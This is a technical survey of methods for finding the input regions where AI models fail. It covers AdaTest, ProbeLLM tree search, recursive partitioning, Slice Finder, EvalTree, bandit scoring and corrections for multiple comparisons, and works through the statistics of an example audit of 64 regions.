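The regions in AdaTest are topics that a person has named, so they have a usable description from the start. But the tests filed under a topic don't show its failure rate, which is true of any adaptive search. If the search finds thirty sentences about immigration that a classifier gets wrong, auditors know that the classifier can fail on the subject, but not whether it fails on 3% or 60% of such sentences.

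Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, thought AdaTest gave people too little control. It suggests tests similar to those already in a topic, so the suggestions are likely to lack variety, and the user can't easily steer them elsewhere. Their version, AdaTest++, lets the user ask for tests in plain language. It also offers prompt templates based on how six experts on algorithmic harms approached an audit, and shows the topics explored so far as a tree.

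Six industry practitioners each used AdaTest++ for half an hour on either a commercial sentiment classifier or a question-answering bot. They found an average of 0.83 failures per minute and covered 26 topics in total. Rastogi and colleagues cite rates of 0.2 to 0.5 per minute for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest in earlier studies, but those studies made the task easier by giving users a specific topic and some starting tests. The AdaTest++ study had no control group, so it is hard to say how much the new features helped.

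A language model can also run the search instead of a person. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) uses one as an "evaluator agent" that studies another model's mistakes and writes harder questions. The target model first answers an ordinary benchmark and gives its reasoning. The agent reads a sample of the results, writes a short profile of the target's apparent weaknesses, and proposes a question to test that profile. It then revises the profile based on the result.

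When the agent knew which questions the target had got wrong, it wrote significantly harder ones than when it saw a random sample without that information. Seeing the target's reasoning helped further, and so did seeing more examples, up to about 16 to 32.

A separate judge model rejected between 40% and 70% of the agent's questions as invalid or too easy, and a check for near-duplicates removed another 20% to 50%. If the second range is a share of the questions that passed the judge, the agent had to write between two and seven questions for each one it kept. Besides keeping the questions varied, the duplicate check stops an agent from finding one weakness, rephrasing the same question 50 times and making the target look far worse than it is.

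The profile is the closest thing to a region in this method. For legal questions, the agents found that GPT-4o-mini did poorly on long clauses containing several exceptions, and on clauses that looked alike but differed in wording. A lawyer could recognise such a clause in advance, so these descriptions are more useful than a list of failed questions. But they are still hypotheses, and Johnson and colleagues found that hypotheses of this kind were wrong quite often.

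### Test generation as a tree search

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit rule for choosing which earlier test to build on. It starts from benchmark questions that the target model got wrong and grows two trees of new questions from them. Each node is a question the target has answered, and its children are questions that a language model wrote after seeing that question.

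One tree, called "Macro", is for broad search. The system clusters the questions asked so far, takes a typical question from each cluster, and asks the generator for a question on a different topic. The other tree, "Micro", is for local search. The generator makes small changes to an existing question, such as swapping a name or a quantity, to see whether the failure recurs. In both trees, the generator can search the web and run Python code to work out the correct answer.

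For each node $u$, the system records $N(u)$, the number of tests generated from it or from its descendants, and $E(u)$, the number of those that the target failed. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p(u) = \frac{E(u)}{\max\{1, N(u)\}}.$$

To choose among the children of $u$, the system gives each child $v$ the score

$$\hat p(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\max\{1,N(u)\})}{\max\{1,N(v)\}}}$$

and follows the highest. This is a version of the upper confidence bound, in which the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the system favours branches with few tests.

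Suppose a node has 50 tests below it. One child has 12 failures in 20 tests, and another has one failure in four. With $\beta = 1$, the first child scores 1.04 and the second 1.24, so the system goes back to the less tested child. With $\beta = 0.5$, the scores are 0.82 and 0.74, and it stays with the one with the higher failure rate.

The system uses the same rule to choose between the broad and the local tree. It then moves down the tree until it reaches a node with room for another child, generates a question there, tests the target on it, and updates the counts along the whole path.

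As with AdaTest's topics, $\hat p(u)$ isn't the failure rate on questions that users ask, because a generator wrote the questions to build on earlier failures. Huang and colleagues also argue that the system's average regret approaches zero, where regret is the shortfall in failures compared with always testing the most productive branch. That goal is less well suited to an auditor looking for different weaknesses, because a search that met it perfectly would use nearly all of its budget on one.

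They also prove that local search will confirm a failing region with high probability, but they count a single further failure as confirmation. If every variant of a failed question has at least a probability $p$ of failing, then $n$ independent variants will produce at least one more failure with probability at least $1-(1-p)^n$. This is correct, but a second failure is weak evidence of a failing region. In a sound region with a failure rate of 2%, 30 tests would produce at least one failure 45% of the time.

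After the search, the system tries to group the failures into regions. A language model describes what went wrong in each case, and the system clusters the failures using both the question and this description. It then shows a language model some typical failures from each cluster, along with failures near the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target got right. These pairs should help the language model describe where the weakness stops, which Domino doesn't attempt. One resulting description covers multi-step calculations on 32-bit numbers, in which a small early error makes everything after it wrong.

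Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks. They also compared their system with two others, AutoDetect and PAIR, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target. AutoDetect uses a language model to identify topics on which the target did badly and write harder questions about them. PAIR, designed to get around a model's safety training, repeatedly rewrites one prompt.

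| Method | Questions that the target failed, average over five benchmarks | Failures that fitted no cluster |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | 80% | 37% |
| AutoDetect | 50% | 61% |
| PAIR | 41% | 77% |

The comparison favours ProbeLLM for reasons that have little to do with tree search. ProbeLLM starts from questions that the target has already failed, whereas the other two methods start from ordinary benchmark questions. The three also ran with different budgets and stopping rules, and the researchers call PAIR a reference point rather than a strict competitor. A better test of tree search would have used a baseline with the same generator, tools and starting questions that chose at random which question to build on.

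Generating and checking a question cost less than 10 cents on average. At that price, finding a failure with questions based on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU would cost less than 12 cents for Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 86% of them, and less than 28 cents for DeepSeek V3.2, which failed 36%. Some of these apparent failures are probably due to wrong reference answers, since five people who checked a sample of questions judged 93.6% of the reference answers to be correct. If 6.4% of all the reference answers were wrong, they could account for up to about a sixth of DeepSeek's apparent failures.

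ProbeLLM does more than the other systems to group individual failures into regions. But more than a third of the failures in the Llama test fitted no cluster, and people checked only whether the clusters were coherent and matched their descriptions. Coherence didn't predict correctness in the study with students, so the descriptions still need to be tested by writing new questions that fit each one and measuring how often the target fails.

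### Can a search find what its language model can't imagine?

If a language model writes the tests, the search might miss failures on topics that the model rarely writes about. For example, a model that rarely mentions land disputes in rural Ghana would seldom test how a chatbot handles them, even with a good method for choosing among the tests it generates. Clustering real inputs avoids this problem, but it can only separate inputs that the embedding represents differently.

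Some evidence supports the objection. In the AdaTest++ study, the practitioners themselves wrote roughly a fifth of the failing tests for the sentiment classifier and more than a third of those for the question-answering bot. Those testing the bot at first relied largely on personal experience. One tried simple arithmetic after noticing a child's maths textbook nearby, and another recalled the kind of question they usually typed into a search engine. When Brown and colleagues looked for inconsistent forecasts, the share of questions about sports and about politics and economics fell as the search went on, while technology and AI stayed prominent. The agent may have found a real weakness, or it may have tended to return to the same subjects.

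What a language model comes up with depends a lot on the prompt. Ribeiro and Lundberg describe a team building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already tested it with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write extra training examples. Two members then spent an hour with AdaTest, which used the same GPT-3, and found kinds of failure they hadn't thought to test, such as tasks in sentences that begin with "While". GPT-3 could evidently write such sentences already, but it needed feedback on where the team's model failed to produce them.

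A generator also doesn't need to be better than its target. The question-answering bot in the AdaTest++ study ran on the same model that suggested the tests, and GPT-4o wrote questions that another copy of GPT-4o got wrong. In ProbeLLM, Llama 3.3 70B produced questions that GPT-5.2 failed 46% of the time, compared with 32% for questions from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Faulty questions may explain some of that gap, since a weaker generator would probably write more of them. But the general point is plausible, because writing a hard question is often easier than answering it, especially when a web search or a Python program can supply the answer.

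These results show that a generator can find failures that neither it nor its users had predicted, but not how many it misses. Huang and colleagues report that most of their clusters contained no failures from existing benchmarks, but machine-written questions might form separate clusters simply because their style is different. They also ran three generators but did not report whether these found the same weaknesses, which would have been a useful check. A better test would be to plant weak regions in a model, as Eyuboglu and colleagues did with classifiers, and count how many the search finds.

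An auditor can start the search from real user prompts, which ProbeLLM accepts in place of benchmark questions. The local search would then explore prompts close to what people actually ask, though the broad search would still depend on what the generator produced.

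## How does recursive partitioning work, and how often does it reach the failing region?

Recursive partitioning splits the inputs into parts, then keeps splitting those parts until they are small. This produces a tree, with all the inputs at the root and the smallest regions, called leaves, at the ends of the branches. To start, the auditor needs only some attributes to split on, such as language or length, rather than a list of regions. The method also looks efficient, because six halvings narrow 64 regions to one.

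The early splits compare averages over many regions, so a small failing region barely changes them. In the audit of 64 regions, an auditor who uses all 1,920 queries to follow the worse half at each split reaches the failing region about 25% of the time. Testing every region equally and naming the one with the most failures would be right about 59% of the time.

### Growing a tree from failures

The auditor first scores a batch of outputs drawn from all the inputs. The auditor then measures how well splitting on each attribute would separate failures from passes, and keeps the split with the largest gain. The auditor draws most of the next batch from the part with the higher failure rate and looks for the best split there again. The search stops when the parts are too small to matter, when no split reaches a minimum gain, or when the budget runs out.

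Many tree-building programs measure the gain as CART does (the name is short for "classification and regression trees"). If a part has failure rate $p$, its Gini impurity is $2p(1-p)$, the probability that one of two randomly chosen outputs passes and the other fails. The gain is the impurity before the split minus the average impurity afterwards, weighted by size. Suppose a split divides $N$ outputs into groups of $a$ and $b$, with failure rates $p_a$ and $p_b$. Since $p = (a p_a + b p_b)/N$, the gain simplifies to

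$$\frac{2ab}{N^2}\,(p_a - p_b)^2.$$

The gain depends on the square of the difference in failure rates, so halving the difference quarters the gain. The choice of permitted splits is therefore very important. If the auditor can only divide the 64 regions into halves, the true gain of the correct first split is about 0.000005. If the auditor can separate one region from the other 63 in a single step, the true gain is about 0.0003, which is 63 times as large.

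Even a split unrelated to failures has an average gain of $2p(1-p)/N$ by chance, which is 0.00012 for 320 outputs and a 2% failure rate. That is 25 times the true gain from splitting the regions into the correct halves. With dozens of attributes to choose from, an unrelated one will usually show the largest gain. The chosen split also tends to overstate the real difference, so an ordinary significance test on it isn't valid.

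### Trees grown on outcomes and trees grown on content

In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) tried two ways of finding weak regions in data that a model had already processed. Their tool, Slice Finder, can train a CART tree to separate a model's mistakes from its correct answers, then check the tree's parts from the top down. It can also search a lattice of every combination of attribute values, checking single conditions, such as "married", then pairs, then triples.

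Both methods look for regions with a large enough effect size, which is the difference in average loss between a region and all other inputs, divided by a typical standard deviation. Many of the experiments used a minimum of 0.4. With pass/fail scores, the failing region in the 64-region audit has an effect size of just under 0.4, and the half that contains it has one of 0.02. The lattice search can still reach the region through that half because it keeps adding conditions to combinations that look sound. It stops adding them only to combinations it has already found to be weak.

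The lattice search was consistently more accurate than the tree on synthetic data with planted weak regions. Some of these regions overlapped, and a tree can find at most one of two overlapping regions because it puts each input in exactly one leaf. On 984 credit card transactions, the tree found no more than seven weak regions before its leaves became too small to split. On census data, the lattice search described each of its top five regions with a single condition, and the regions held between 67 and 14,065 people. Two of the tree's top five held only seven and five people, and the seven-person region took four conditions to describe.

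The tree was sometimes faster, especially when the user wanted fewer than five regions. Both methods gave similar results on the full census data and on a 1/128 sample of about 230 people. This similarity is less surprising given that the largest weak region contained nearly half of the dataset. For these comparisons, Chung and colleagues treated every region as statistically significant, so the results don't measure how many reports would have been false alarms.

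*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the tree before looking at any results. A language model first describes the capability that each benchmark question tests, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". The method converts these descriptions into embeddings, groups them into clusters, and keeps dividing the clusters until every leaf is a single question. A language model then describes each branch by summarising the descriptions of the branches below it.

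EvalTree uses the test results only at this point. At each branch, it tests whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen limit. It reports a branch only if all of its sufficiently large sub-branches are also below the limit. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic, EvalTree therefore searches further down for the part of algebra where the model is weak. It also keeps searching below branches with good average accuracy. This requires many tests, and Zeng and colleagues don't correct for multiple testing.

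Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with TextDiff, which asks a language model how failed questions differ from passed ones, and QualEval, which sorts questions into a single list of capabilities. On synthetic results with ten planted weaknesses, EvalTree's findings usually matched the planted weaknesses more closely than either alternative's did. Naming 20 weaknesses on a mathematics benchmark cost about 20 times as much in language model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about eight times as much with QualEval. None of the three methods grew a tree by splitting on outcomes.

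In a more convincing check, Zeng and colleagues placed new questions in the tree by their content, without looking at whether the model had answered them correctly. Accuracy on the questions that fell into weak branches was generally below the limit, as it should be if the weaknesses are real.

The content tree can also expose errors in scoring. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a branch about communication in sensitive contexts. Many requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

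Content trees don't use outcomes, so chance failures can't affect their splits. But these trees can only isolate failures that correspond to the content descriptions. If a model fails on questions with unusual formatting, a tree organised by mathematical skill will scatter those failures across its branches. A tree grown on outcomes could find them if someone had recorded formatting as an attribute.

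### What happens when the auditor follows the worse half?

Suppose the auditor arranges the 64 regions in a binary tree, with 32 on each side of the first split. The half without the failing region has a failure rate of 2%. The other half has a rate of

$$\frac{31 \times 2\% + 12\%}{32} \approx 2.31\%.$$

The auditor would need about 34,000 queries in each half to detect this difference with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. At the last split, which compares the failing region with a single sound one, about 100 queries per region would be enough.

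The auditor doesn't have enough queries to do this at every level, but could instead follow whichever half shows more failures, tossing a coin if they are equal. With 320 new queries at each of the six levels, each half gets 160. The last column of the table gives the probability of choosing the correct half, assuming that all earlier choices were correct.

| Regions in each half | Failure rate of the half with the failing region | Queries per half for 80% power | Chance of choosing correctly with 160 queries per half |
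|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.31% | 33,900 | 57% |
| 16 | 2.63% | 9,100 | 64% |
| 8 | 3.25% | 2,600 | 76% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 790 | 90% |
| 2 | 7% | 270 | 99% |
| 1 | 12% | 100 | over 99.9% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives about a 25% chance of reaching the failing region. Nearly all of the searches that miss it go wrong in the first three choices, since the auditor gets all three right only 28% of the time. Once the search reaches the failing region, the evidence is strong, with about 19 failures in 160 queries compared with about three in a sound region.

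Moving queries from the later levels to the earlier ones barely helps. Under a normal approximation, the best division of the 1,920 queries raises the success rate to only about 26%. The two-stage audit, which starts with the individual regions, finds and confirms the failing region 64% of the time.

Top-down search does badly here because a query sent to a large part of the tree still tests only one input. Of the 320 queries at the first level, only about five land in the failing region. A laboratory that pools blood samples can test dozens of patients at once, and one infected sample can turn the whole pool positive. An auditor cannot pool inputs this way, so a query near the top of the tree reveals less than one near the bottom, although both use one query.

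The procedure also wastes information if the auditor doesn't keep track of which region each failure came from. Five failures in the worse half mean something different if three of them came from the same region. Keeping the individual results and reviewing them before each split would improve on the 25%.

Trees built this way are unstable as well as inaccurate. If two auditors ran the same top-down audit independently, they would choose different halves at the first split about 49% of the time, and everything below that split would then differ. They would finish at the same region only about 7% of the time. Getting a different answer from a repeated search therefore doesn't show that the model has changed.

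### Turning back after a wrong choice

One improvement is to let the search go back up the tree. Wang, Cohen and Zhao (2016) analysed such a method in *Information-Directed Random Walk for Rare Event Detection in Hierarchical Processes*. They wanted to find one anomalous process among $M$ arranged in a binary tree, where a single measurement can combine all the processes below a branch.

The walk starts at the root. At each branch, it takes a fixed number of measurements from both sub-branches and scores each sub-branch by summing the log-likelihood ratios of its measurements. A measurement raises the score if it is more likely with an anomaly present than without one, and lowers it otherwise. If both scores are negative, the walk goes back up a level. If not, it moves to the sub-branch with the higher score.

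At a leaf, the walk takes one measurement at a time. It returns to the branch above if the leaf's score falls below zero, and reports the leaf as the anomaly once the score exceeds $\log\frac{\log_2 M}{c}$, where $c$ is the penalty for a measurement relative to the penalty for a wrong report.

Each local decision only needs to be right more than half the time, because the walk then moves towards the anomaly more often than away from it. If measurements at every level carry at least some fixed amount of information, the expected number of measurements grows in proportion to $\log_2 M$. Doubling the number of processes then adds one more level of measurements.

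Wang and colleagues simulated a search for one internet traffic flow with 1,000 times the normal rate. Even with only 20 flows, the walk needed about a third as many measurements as the Chernoff test, a classic method that in this setting checks only individual flows. Traffic suits the walk because a group's rate is the sum of its flows' rates, so a group of 64 flows that includes the busy one carries about 17 times as much traffic as a group that doesn't. In the audit, the half with the failing region fails only 1.16 times as often as the other half.

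Wang and colleagues also studied what happens when combined measurements become less informative higher up the tree. In one version, the information in a measurement falls by a factor of $\alpha^2$ with each level. They proved that the number of measurements grows no faster than

$$M^{\log_2 \alpha^2}.$$

This is slower than $M$ only if $\alpha$ is below $\sqrt{2}$. Above that, the proof no longer shows any advantage over checking every process.

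They didn't apply this result to averaged failure rates, but it is easy to derive what it would imply. If one of $2^l$ regions has a failure rate that is $\delta$ higher than the others, the average for the group rises by $\delta/2^l$. For small differences, the information in one pass/fail result is roughly

$$\frac{(\delta/2^l)^2}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the failure rate of the sound regions. Each doubling of the group halves the difference and therefore divides the information by four. So $\alpha^2 = 4$ and $\alpha = 2$, well above the limit of $\sqrt{2}$, and the bound becomes $M^2$.

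The number of queries needed for the first comparison alone grows at this rate, although an upper bound doesn't prove that a search needs that many. In the table, the number of queries for 80% power nearly quadruples with each doubling near the top. Even if sound regions never failed, the information would halve with each level, giving $\alpha = \sqrt{2}$, the value at which the proven advantage disappears.

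The 1,920-query budget is too small for the walk to work as intended. When each side holds 32 regions, a local test would need about 2,400 queries per side to correctly detect, more than half the time, that neither side contains the failing region. The walk also requires knowing how results are distributed with and without a failing region, and an auditor rarely has this information.

AutoSlicer (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022), a tool for large datasets, uses a simpler form of backtracking. Its priority search keeps a queue of regions where the model's performance isn't significantly abnormal, ordered by p-value. At each step, it adds another condition to the regions with the lowest p-values. If one branch looks less promising than another it set aside earlier, the search can return to the earlier one.

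On census data, the priority search took about 12% as much computing time as an exhaustive search. It found 374 significant regions and the exhaustive search found 303, a difference due to random variation in the significance tests. On two larger datasets, only the priority search finished within eight hours. However, any region with a p-value below 0.01 counted as significant, and the census search had about 30,000 candidates, so chance alone could produce a hundred or more significant regions. AutoSlicer also saves computing time but not queries, because it needs scored outputs for the whole dataset.

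### Giving branches a bandit score

Another way to avoid committing too early is to give every branch an upper confidence bound and keep returning to the highest. Jerge and Jana (2026), in *Canopy*, describe the standard version before adding to it. If the search wants the highest failure rate anywhere below branch $v$, it can use the score

$$U(v) = \hat p(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T(v)}} + s(\ell).$$

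The first two terms are the usual bound on the branch's own failure rate, where $T(v)$ is the number of tests in the branch, $t$ is the total number of tests so far, and $c$ is a constant. The last term, $s(\ell)$, allows for how far the failure rate of the worst leaf in a branch at level $\ell$ might exceed the branch's average. Jerge and Jana call this gap "aggregation bias", and it is what an auditor sees as dilution. The search also caps a branch's score at the highest score among its sub-branches, which lets it rule out a branch after examining its parts.

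Huang and colleagues' scoring rule in ProbeLLM has no equivalent of $s(\ell)$. It accounts for the chance that a branch's true average is higher than the observed one, but not that the average really is low and one part of the branch is still bad.

The allowance is hard to choose. Standard methods assume smoothness: nearby leaves have similar values, so the allowance $s(\ell)$ shrinks by a constant factor at each level down the tree. In the 64-region audit, the failing region sits next to a sound one whose failure rate is 10 percentage points lower. If the allowance halves at each level, it must be 10 points for a pair of regions, 20 for a group of four, and 160 for half of the tree. An allowance above 100 points rules nothing out, so the score gives no guidance near the top.

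Jerge and Jana propose estimating from the data where smoothness fails. Their method, Canopy, measures random leaves below a branch in a way that uses few resources, and checks whether the measurements vary more than they should in a smooth branch. It then makes more resource-intensive measurements of individual leaves, but only in the branches that fail the check. When the task was to find the ten best models in a pool of 1,000, Canopy found 2.9 times as many of them as the strongest method that ignored the tree.

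This wouldn't transfer directly to a pass/fail audit. A single query from a random region below a branch fails with a probability equal to the branch's average failure rate, however much the rates vary between regions. A branch where every region fails 7% of the time gives the same distribution of results as one where half the regions fail 2% of the time and half fail 12%. The auditor would need at least two queries in the same region to learn anything about the variation. Canopy's mathematical guarantee also assumes bell-curve noise of known size.

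Jerge and Jana prove a limit relevant to audits. Swapping the values of the leaves within a branch doesn't change any branch-level measurement, so these measurements can't reveal which leaf is worst. Once the search has narrowed the problem to a branch with one unusual leaf, it has to test the leaves themselves, and the number of tests can't be reduced by more than a logarithmic factor.

Some optimisation methods score a region by its best result rather than its average. *Improving LLM-Based Global Optimization with Search Space Partitioning* (Schwanke, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) describes HOLLM, which scores regions this way and uses a language model to suggest points to test within selected regions. Regions also score higher if they are large or have variable results. HOLLM selects regions at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. It rebuilds the whole tree after every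 round, so an early split doesn't permanently constrain the search.

The maximum makes sense for graded scores, such as how much harm a response could do, but is of little use with pass/fail results, because one failure gives a region the highest possible value. On a vehicle safety design problem, HOLLM's full score worked better than versions that used only past results or only unexplored regions, and choosing regions uniformly worked worst. HOLLM also did well with added noise, but the noise was only 1% of the range of values, far less than in a pass/fail audit. Schwanke and colleagues offer no formal guarantees.

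One of their simpler experiments may be more useful to auditors who rely on generated tests. When they asked Gemini 1.5 for 80 points spread evenly over a square, the points clustered and left gaps. Asking for five points in each of 16 smaller squares covered the area much better. An auditor could ask a generator for tests within each part of a tree, rather than for variety in general.

### Failures that no single split reveals

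Dilution shrinks the difference that a split can detect, and some combinations of attributes remove it entirely. Suppose an assistant answers questions about documents, and the question and the document can each be in English or French. It fails 2% of the time when the languages match and 12% when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the failure rate is 7% for each question language and each document language, so a first split on either attribute has a true gain of zero. If a tree happened to split on one anyway, a split on the other would then separate failure rates of 2% and 12%.

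Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, studied this problem for CART and similar methods that choose one split at a time. They considered outcomes that depend on only a few of $d$ yes/no attributes, with every combination equally likely. They proved that when the relevant attributes hide each other, as in the language example, these methods can't distinguish them from irrelevant ones and split more or less at random, so the number of samples they need grows exponentially with $d$. Random forests, which average many trees, have the same problem.

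CART needs a number of samples proportional only to $\log d$ when the outcome has the "merged staircase property". This means that one can list the separate effects and interactions so that each brings in at most one new attribute. For example, an outcome could depend on $x_1$, on $x_2$, and on the product $x_1x_2x_3$, because only $x_3$ is new in the last term. If it depended only on $x_1x_2$, two new attributes would arrive together. (The result for $\log d$ also excludes special cases in which effects cancel exactly.)

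A typical localised failure has the property. If a model fails on legal questions in Spanish, then legal questions fail slightly more often than average, and so do questions in Spanish. Likewise, if six yes/no attributes define the 64 regions, each of the six raises the failure rate a little. Auditors therefore seem to have less reason to worry about separate effects that cancel exactly than about ones that are diluted. Tan and colleagues also show that the difficulty grows gradually as the separate effects weaken. If finding an interaction depends on first noticing a weak separate effect, halving that effect roughly quadruples the number of samples CART needs.

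In theory, an auditor could avoid the problem by choosing the best of all possible trees instead of choosing one split at a time. Tan and colleagues show that this needs a number of samples proportional to $\log d$ whether or not the staircase property holds, but the computation is infeasible for large problems. Slice Finder's lattice search is a practical compromise that would reach "English question and French document" at its second level. AutoSlicer's priority search might reach the same combination late or never, because neither condition looks promising by itself.

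### Starting lower in the tree or with prior knowledge

When the auditor has a list of small regions, the simplest remedy for dilution is to skip the top of the tree. Suppose the auditor starts with 16 blocks of four regions, makes 60 queries in each, and then divides the remaining 960 queries among the four regions in the worst block. This finds the failing region about a third of the time, which is better than 25% but well below the 59% from testing all 64 regions equally. Keeping several suspicious blocks instead of one would help, for the same reason that the two-stage audit keeps every region with a failure.

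Starting with the smallest regions requires a lot of sampling when there are thousands of them. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025), which treats topics as the arms of a bandit, identifies the initial round of sampling as the main burden. It notes that an upper confidence bound wouldn't remove this burden, because the search would still have to sample every starting topic. One of its algorithms can instead estimate an untested topic's difficulty from similar topics, once it has results for at least two of them. This works if similar topics tend to be similarly difficult, but it could easily miss a failure confined to one topic.

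Prior knowledge can also replace the earliest splits, which are the least reliable. If the auditor knew which half of the 64 regions contained the failing one, perhaps because an earlier version of the model had failed there, the top-down search could skip the first split. With the same 320 queries at each remaining level, its success rate would rise from 25% to 43%. Knowing the right quarter would let the search skip two splits, which would raise the success rate to 67% and reduce the total from 1,920 queries to 1,280.

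*FailureScope* (2026) tests a version of this idea on 18 language models. For each model, it builds a taxonomy of weaknesses from the other 17 models' results, then measures how well a limited number of questions can recover the remaining model's weaknesses. Sampling according to the taxonomy worked best with a moderate number of questions. With more questions, methods that didn't use the taxonomy caught up and then did better. One adaptive method, which ignored the taxonomy and chose individually informative questions, recovered nothing useful with 25 questions or fewer but did very well with the largest number tested.

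Experience with other models therefore seems most useful when queries are scarce. It can also mislead, because a new model may have a weakness that none of the earlier ones had. An auditor who uses such a taxonomy to decide where to start should probably save some queries for the branches where it predicts no failures.

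## What do corrections for multiple comparisons cost the auditor?

Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before the auditor reports a region, so they also make real failures easier to miss. In an audit of 64 regions with 30 queries in each, the simplest correction cuts the average number of false alarms from 1.4 to about 0.02, but it also cuts the chance of catching the failing region from 72% to 29%. The loss is smaller if several regions are failing, or if the auditor can retest a few suspicious regions on new inputs.

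### The price in the audit of 64 regions

Suppose the auditor tests each region against the null hypothesis that it fails 2% of the time. In 30 queries, a region with that failure rate produces at least two failures 12% of the time and at least three 2.2% of the time. An auditor who uses the conventional 5% significance level will therefore flag any region with three or more failures. The region with the 12% failure rate will be flagged 72% of the time.

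Each of the 63 sound regions is unlikely to produce three failures, but together they cause an average of 1.4 false alarms per audit, and 75% of audits contain at least one. About two thirds of the regions that the auditor flags are sound.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. The auditor needs five failures in a region to meet this threshold, because four have a p-value of 0.0029 and five have a p-value of 0.0003.

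| Failures needed to report a region | Chance of reporting the failing region | Average number of sound regions reported | Chance of reporting any sound region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 1.4 | 75% |
| 4 | 49% | 0.18 | 17% |
| 5 | 29% | 0.02 | 2% |

The correction is stricter here than it needs to be because failures come in whole numbers. It allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, but requiring five failures lowers the chance to 2%, and requiring four would raise it to 17%. The auditor would need 68 queries per region to get back to a 72% catch rate with the correction, or 4,352 in total, which is more than twice the budget.

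Correcting for multiple comparisons means the auditor catches fewer failures, but this loss grows much more slowly than the number of tests. If the auditor checked the 64 regions under five scoring rules for each of three models, there would be 960 tests instead of 64. With 30 queries per test, the Bonferroni threshold would rise only from five failures to six. Because the samples are so small, that increase would still lower the catch rate from 29% to 14%.

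### How the procedures work

Let $R$ be the number of regions that the auditor reports and $V$ the number of those reports that are false. The family-wise error rate is then $P(V \ge 1)$, and the false discovery rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(1,R)}\right].$$

If no region is failing, every report is false, and the family-wise error rate equals the false discovery rate. Otherwise the false discovery rate is less strict, because one false report among ten adds less to it than one false report on its own. A regulator who might act on any single finding would probably care more about the family-wise error rate, and a developer who wants a list of things to investigate would care more about the false discovery rate.

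The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate because the chance of at least one false report can't exceed the sum of the chances of a false report in each test. With $L$ tests at level $\alpha/L$, that sum is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds however the results in different regions are related.

Holm's procedure refines the Bonferroni correction and is never less powerful. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $\alpha/L$, the second with $\alpha/(L-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The auditor reports every region before that point. In the 64-region audit, the procedure brings no practical gain, because the number of failures required to report a region would drop from five to four only after the auditor had already reported 47 regions.

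The permutation maximum test replaces the calculation with a simulation. The auditor shuffles the passes and failures among all 1,920 inputs, which removes any connection between region and failure, and records the largest number of failures in any one region. The auditor repeats this thousands of times to learn how many failures the worst region tends to have by chance, then reports only regions with more failures than the worst region had in at least 95% of shuffles. With 41 failures in total, some region would have at least four in about 20% of shuffles and at least five in about 2%. The threshold is therefore five again, but this test doesn't require the auditor to know that sound regions fail 2% of the time.

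The permutation test has an advantage over Bonferroni when regions overlap. If an auditor tests both "questions in Spanish" and "legal questions in Spanish", a chance excess of failures in the second also raises the failure count in the first. Bonferroni treats these as two separate chances of a false alarm. The shuffles in the permutation test preserve the overlap, so the threshold rises only as much as needed to control false alarms.

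The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level $q$. The auditor sorts the $L$ p-values, finds the largest $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L},$$

and reports the $r$ regions with the smallest p-values. The bar falls as more regions look bad. With $q = 10\%$ in the 64-region audit, a region that stands out alone still needs five failures, but if two regions have at least four failures each, the auditor reports both.

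The procedure barely helps when only one region is failing, raising the catch rate from 29% to 32%. If eight of the 64 regions had a 12% failure rate, it would catch each of them about 49% of the time, compared with 29% under Bonferroni. Its guarantee applies to the average over many audits and requires the tests to be independent or related in certain benign ways.

Even a less strict correction can detect little when samples are tiny. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether language models change a decision when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the name on a CV or the prestige of a source. They ran 330 tests, covering 11 models and 30 combinations of domain and type of detail, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%. The null hypothesis was that decisions change no more than 5% of the time, roughly the rate they measured for trivial changes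 in wording.

Each model saw only about 10 cases in each combination. By my calculation, a result that stood out alone would have needed five changed decisions out of ten, and a model that truly changed its decision 30% of the time would reach five only 15% of the time. Pooling the models gives about 110 cases per combination and much clearer results. In finance, changing the prestige of a source changed 22.6% of decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.7% to 31.5%. But the auditor can't tell from the pooled figure which models are responsible.

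### Does the auditor need a list of tests in advance?

Bonferroni, Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg and the permutation maximum test all require a complete list of the regions tested, including any that the auditor looked at and dropped. Suppose an auditor looks at all 64 results, picks the three worst regions and divides 0.05 by three. The threshold would be four failures, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 17% instead of the intended 5%.

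α-investing doesn't need the list. The auditor starts with an allowance, known as α-wealth, and spends part of it on each test. A significant result earns some wealth back, and a non-significant one doesn't. The auditor can keep going, with any number of tests in any order, for as long as some wealth remains. The procedure limits the expected number of false reports divided by the expected number of all reports, a close relative of the false discovery rate.

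Chung and colleagues used α-investing in Slice Finder because the number of regions it will test isn't known in advance. They tested large regions first and staked all the available α-wealth on each test, assuming that most true discoveries would come early. On census data, both α-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg had more power than Bonferroni but produced more false discoveries.

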